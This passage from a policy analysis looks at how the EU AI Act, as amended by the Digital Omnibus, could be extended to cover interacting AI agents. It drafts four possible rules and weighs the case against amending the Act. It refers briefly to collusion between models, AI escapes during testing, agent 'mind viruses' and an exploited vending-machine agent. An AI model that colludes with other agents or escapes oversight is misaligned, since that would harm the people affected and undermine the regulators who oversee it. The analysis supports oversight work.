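- It can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.
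- It receives reports of serious incidents involving the high-risk systems it supervises, and passes them on to the national authority where the provider is based.

The Act now also entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure. This does not guarantee the 38 extra posts the Commission wants.

In the chapter on general-purpose models, the Omnibus amended only the paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. It did not change the definition of systemic risk, the criteria in Annex XIII, the scientific panel's alerts or the Office's powers over model providers. PPC Land reports that a text backed at committee stage in Parliament would have required companies to document incidents involving systemic-risk models in a "consistent manner". The final regulation contains no such rule.

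Lawmakers are very unlikely to have had the summer's break-ins in mind, since the regulation is dated 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and gave member states until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new systems under an authority's supervision. It also softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their employees' understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

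The Omnibus also introduced the bans on nudification apps and on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material. One of its recitals justifies both bans by developments since lawmakers adopted the Act. A law meant to simplify the rules can therefore respond to a new danger, at least when the harm is obvious and few people defend the product. Interaction between agents is harder to define, and a rule on it would need much more negotiation.

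The Commission's proposal for a separate, broader Digital Omnibus, which would amend eight digital laws, may soon offer another chance to legislate. According to a guide on Mondaq, negotiations are expected to last well into 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a later "fitness check" of how the EU's digital laws work together. The same briefing explains that the Omnibus on AI has the same legal basis as the Act, a treaty article on improving the single market. A law on agent platforms could probably use it too, because different national rules for such platforms would divide that market.

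#### The reviews in Article 112

The Act also requires the Commission to review it regularly:

| When | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Supervision as a whole, and whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| By 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including whether enforcement needs an EU agency |
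| By 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked in the first years |

The Omnibus left these dates unchanged. The 2029 report must come with a proposal to amend the Act "where appropriate". Article 112 also requires the Commission to propose amendments whenever necessary, taking account of developments in technology, so it can act before then. If it waited for the report, a law that passed as quickly as the Omnibus would enter into force around April 2030, and one that took as long as the original Act would do so around December 2032.

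The Office must develop a method for judging risk to guide these reviews, but that method covers high-risk uses, banned practices and transparency rules. Article 112 does not specifically mention the compute threshold or interactions between systems, so the Commission would examine them only if it chose to.

### Four possible rules for agents

The table gives a plain-language draft of each rule and the least demanding legal route that could introduce it. The last column shows when the rule would change an essential element of the Act, which only new legislation can do.

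| Rule | Draft | Lightest route | When it needs new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count tools and autonomy | "The Commission considers how many AI systems in the EU act through tools on the basis of the model, and how long they work without a person." | Delegated act under Article 52(4) | If use alone could bring an ordinary model into the class |
| Test several agents together | "Before release, the provider tests its model in groups of agents, some of them built on other companies' models." | New version of the Code | If providers of ordinary models had to test too |
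| Share incident data | "Each company whose product took part in an incident files a short form with a common reference number." | Guidelines, for companies that already report | If makers of tools and ordinary agents had to file |
| Designate agent platforms | "A service on which many operators' agents interact keeps logs, knows its operators and assesses the risks of their interaction." | New legislation | Always |

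#### Tools and autonomy

Annex XIII already mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, so a delegated act would only make these criteria measurable. It could require counting the companies whose agents make payments with the model, or measuring the longest task the model completes without help. This would strengthen the case for designating F's model, but F could still rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which a delegated act cannot change.

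#### Tests with several agents

The Code is the natural place for this rule, since it already lists collusion between models as a source of risk. The rule would have to limit the number of combinations tested, because if ten models are in wide use, each provider could test its own model with nine others, or in 36 different groups of three. A workable rule might require each provider to test its model with copies of itself and with the two or three other models it is most likely to interact with.

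Testing an AI agent in one setting may reveal little about how it will behave in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. A later version, with a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Tests should therefore include people who try to exploit the agents, as well as other agents.

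A rule in the Code would directly bind only its signatories, but Article 55 requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods. Once the leading companies routinely test groups of agents, the Commission could argue in its guidelines that such tests are state of the art. A non-signatory such as Meta would then find it harder to omit them.

#### Incident data

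The Commission could start with the reports it already receives, using guidelines and its reporting templates to ask companies to put the same reference number on related reports, whether they concern a model or a high-risk system. A delegated act under Article 53(6) could require A to document whether its model and the software around it can pass on trace numbers, so that companies like B would know this before they build an agent.

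These steps would have helped only partly in the water case, because company C had no duty to report and B probably had none either. Requiring both to report would place a new duty on companies that the Act deliberately left out. That is a political choice and so an essential element.

#### Agent platforms

The Act has no category for a service on which other companies' agents meet, so a delegated act has nothing to amend. A law that created the category could let the Commission adjust the numerical threshold by delegated act, as Article 51 does for models.

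A new law could also borrow from Article 82. Under that article, when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or other public interests, the national authority must require the company to remove the risk. An extended version could let the Commission order a platform to slow bookings for a few days when they pile up. This would fill the gap that the airline strike exposed, where every travel agent behaved lawfully. The power would need a short time limit and quick access to a court, because it would restrict companies that had done nothing wrong.

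In the meantime, Article 95 offers a voluntary alternative. It requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk, and companies or their associations can draw up these codes. Travel companies could agree that their agents will reserve only one seat per traveller. But an agent that ignored the rule would get the last seats for its customers, so companies might leave the code after the first strike.

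### The proposals of 2026 and the case for leaving the Act alone

Few of the reforms proposed in 2026 concern interactions between agents. The four members of the European Parliament who see "legislative gaps" want liability rules, which would help victims after an attack. Brando Benifei, one of the four, also told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that Europe should build its own capabilities, including a publicly funded "CERN for AI", and work more closely with countries such as Canada. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed talks with the main AI developers to "pace" the technology's growth. None of this requires a change to the AI Act, although the Commission could use the Act in such talks.

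Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance on incidents to cover unexpected behaviour between systems, which the Commission could do without a new law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks do not equip regulators to oversee agents effectively and intervene where necessary, and that policymakers must change course soon. Their criticism suggests a need for continuous monitoring, which would require new powers over the companies that run agents and probably many more staff.

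By early December 2026, no leading AI company appeared to have published a proposal to amend the Act for agents. In public, companies have mostly objected that the EU's rules go too far, as Meta and xAI argued about the Code in 2025.

The Commission says the Act is fit for purpose. A stronger argument against amending it is that nobody has much experience with it yet. The Office's enforcement powers over models are only four months old, and no court has interpreted the research exemption or the definition of systemic risk. If the Commission wins its argument that the Act covers escapes during testing, one of the apparent gaps will be much smaller than critics think.

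The evidence on interaction risk is also thin. The summer's break-ins each involved one developer's models, Moltbook lost most of its agents within months, and the experiments with mind viruses mostly used copies of a single model. Legislators writing a law now would have to guess which kinds of platform will matter. Caputo, who supports stronger oversight, warns that overly specific rules can become a trap when the technology changes.

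Amending the Act is also politically risky, because Parliament and the Council can strengthen or weaken the Commission's proposal. Supporters of stricter rules for agents might end up with another delay, particularly while the US government opposes regulation and European companies complain about costs.

These are good reasons not to rush a law on agent platforms. They are much weaker objections to a new version of the Code or to matching incident reports, which would require few resources and produce the missing evidence. If the Office started both in 2027, it could have a year of results before August 2028, when the Commission must report on whether the Office has enough powers.
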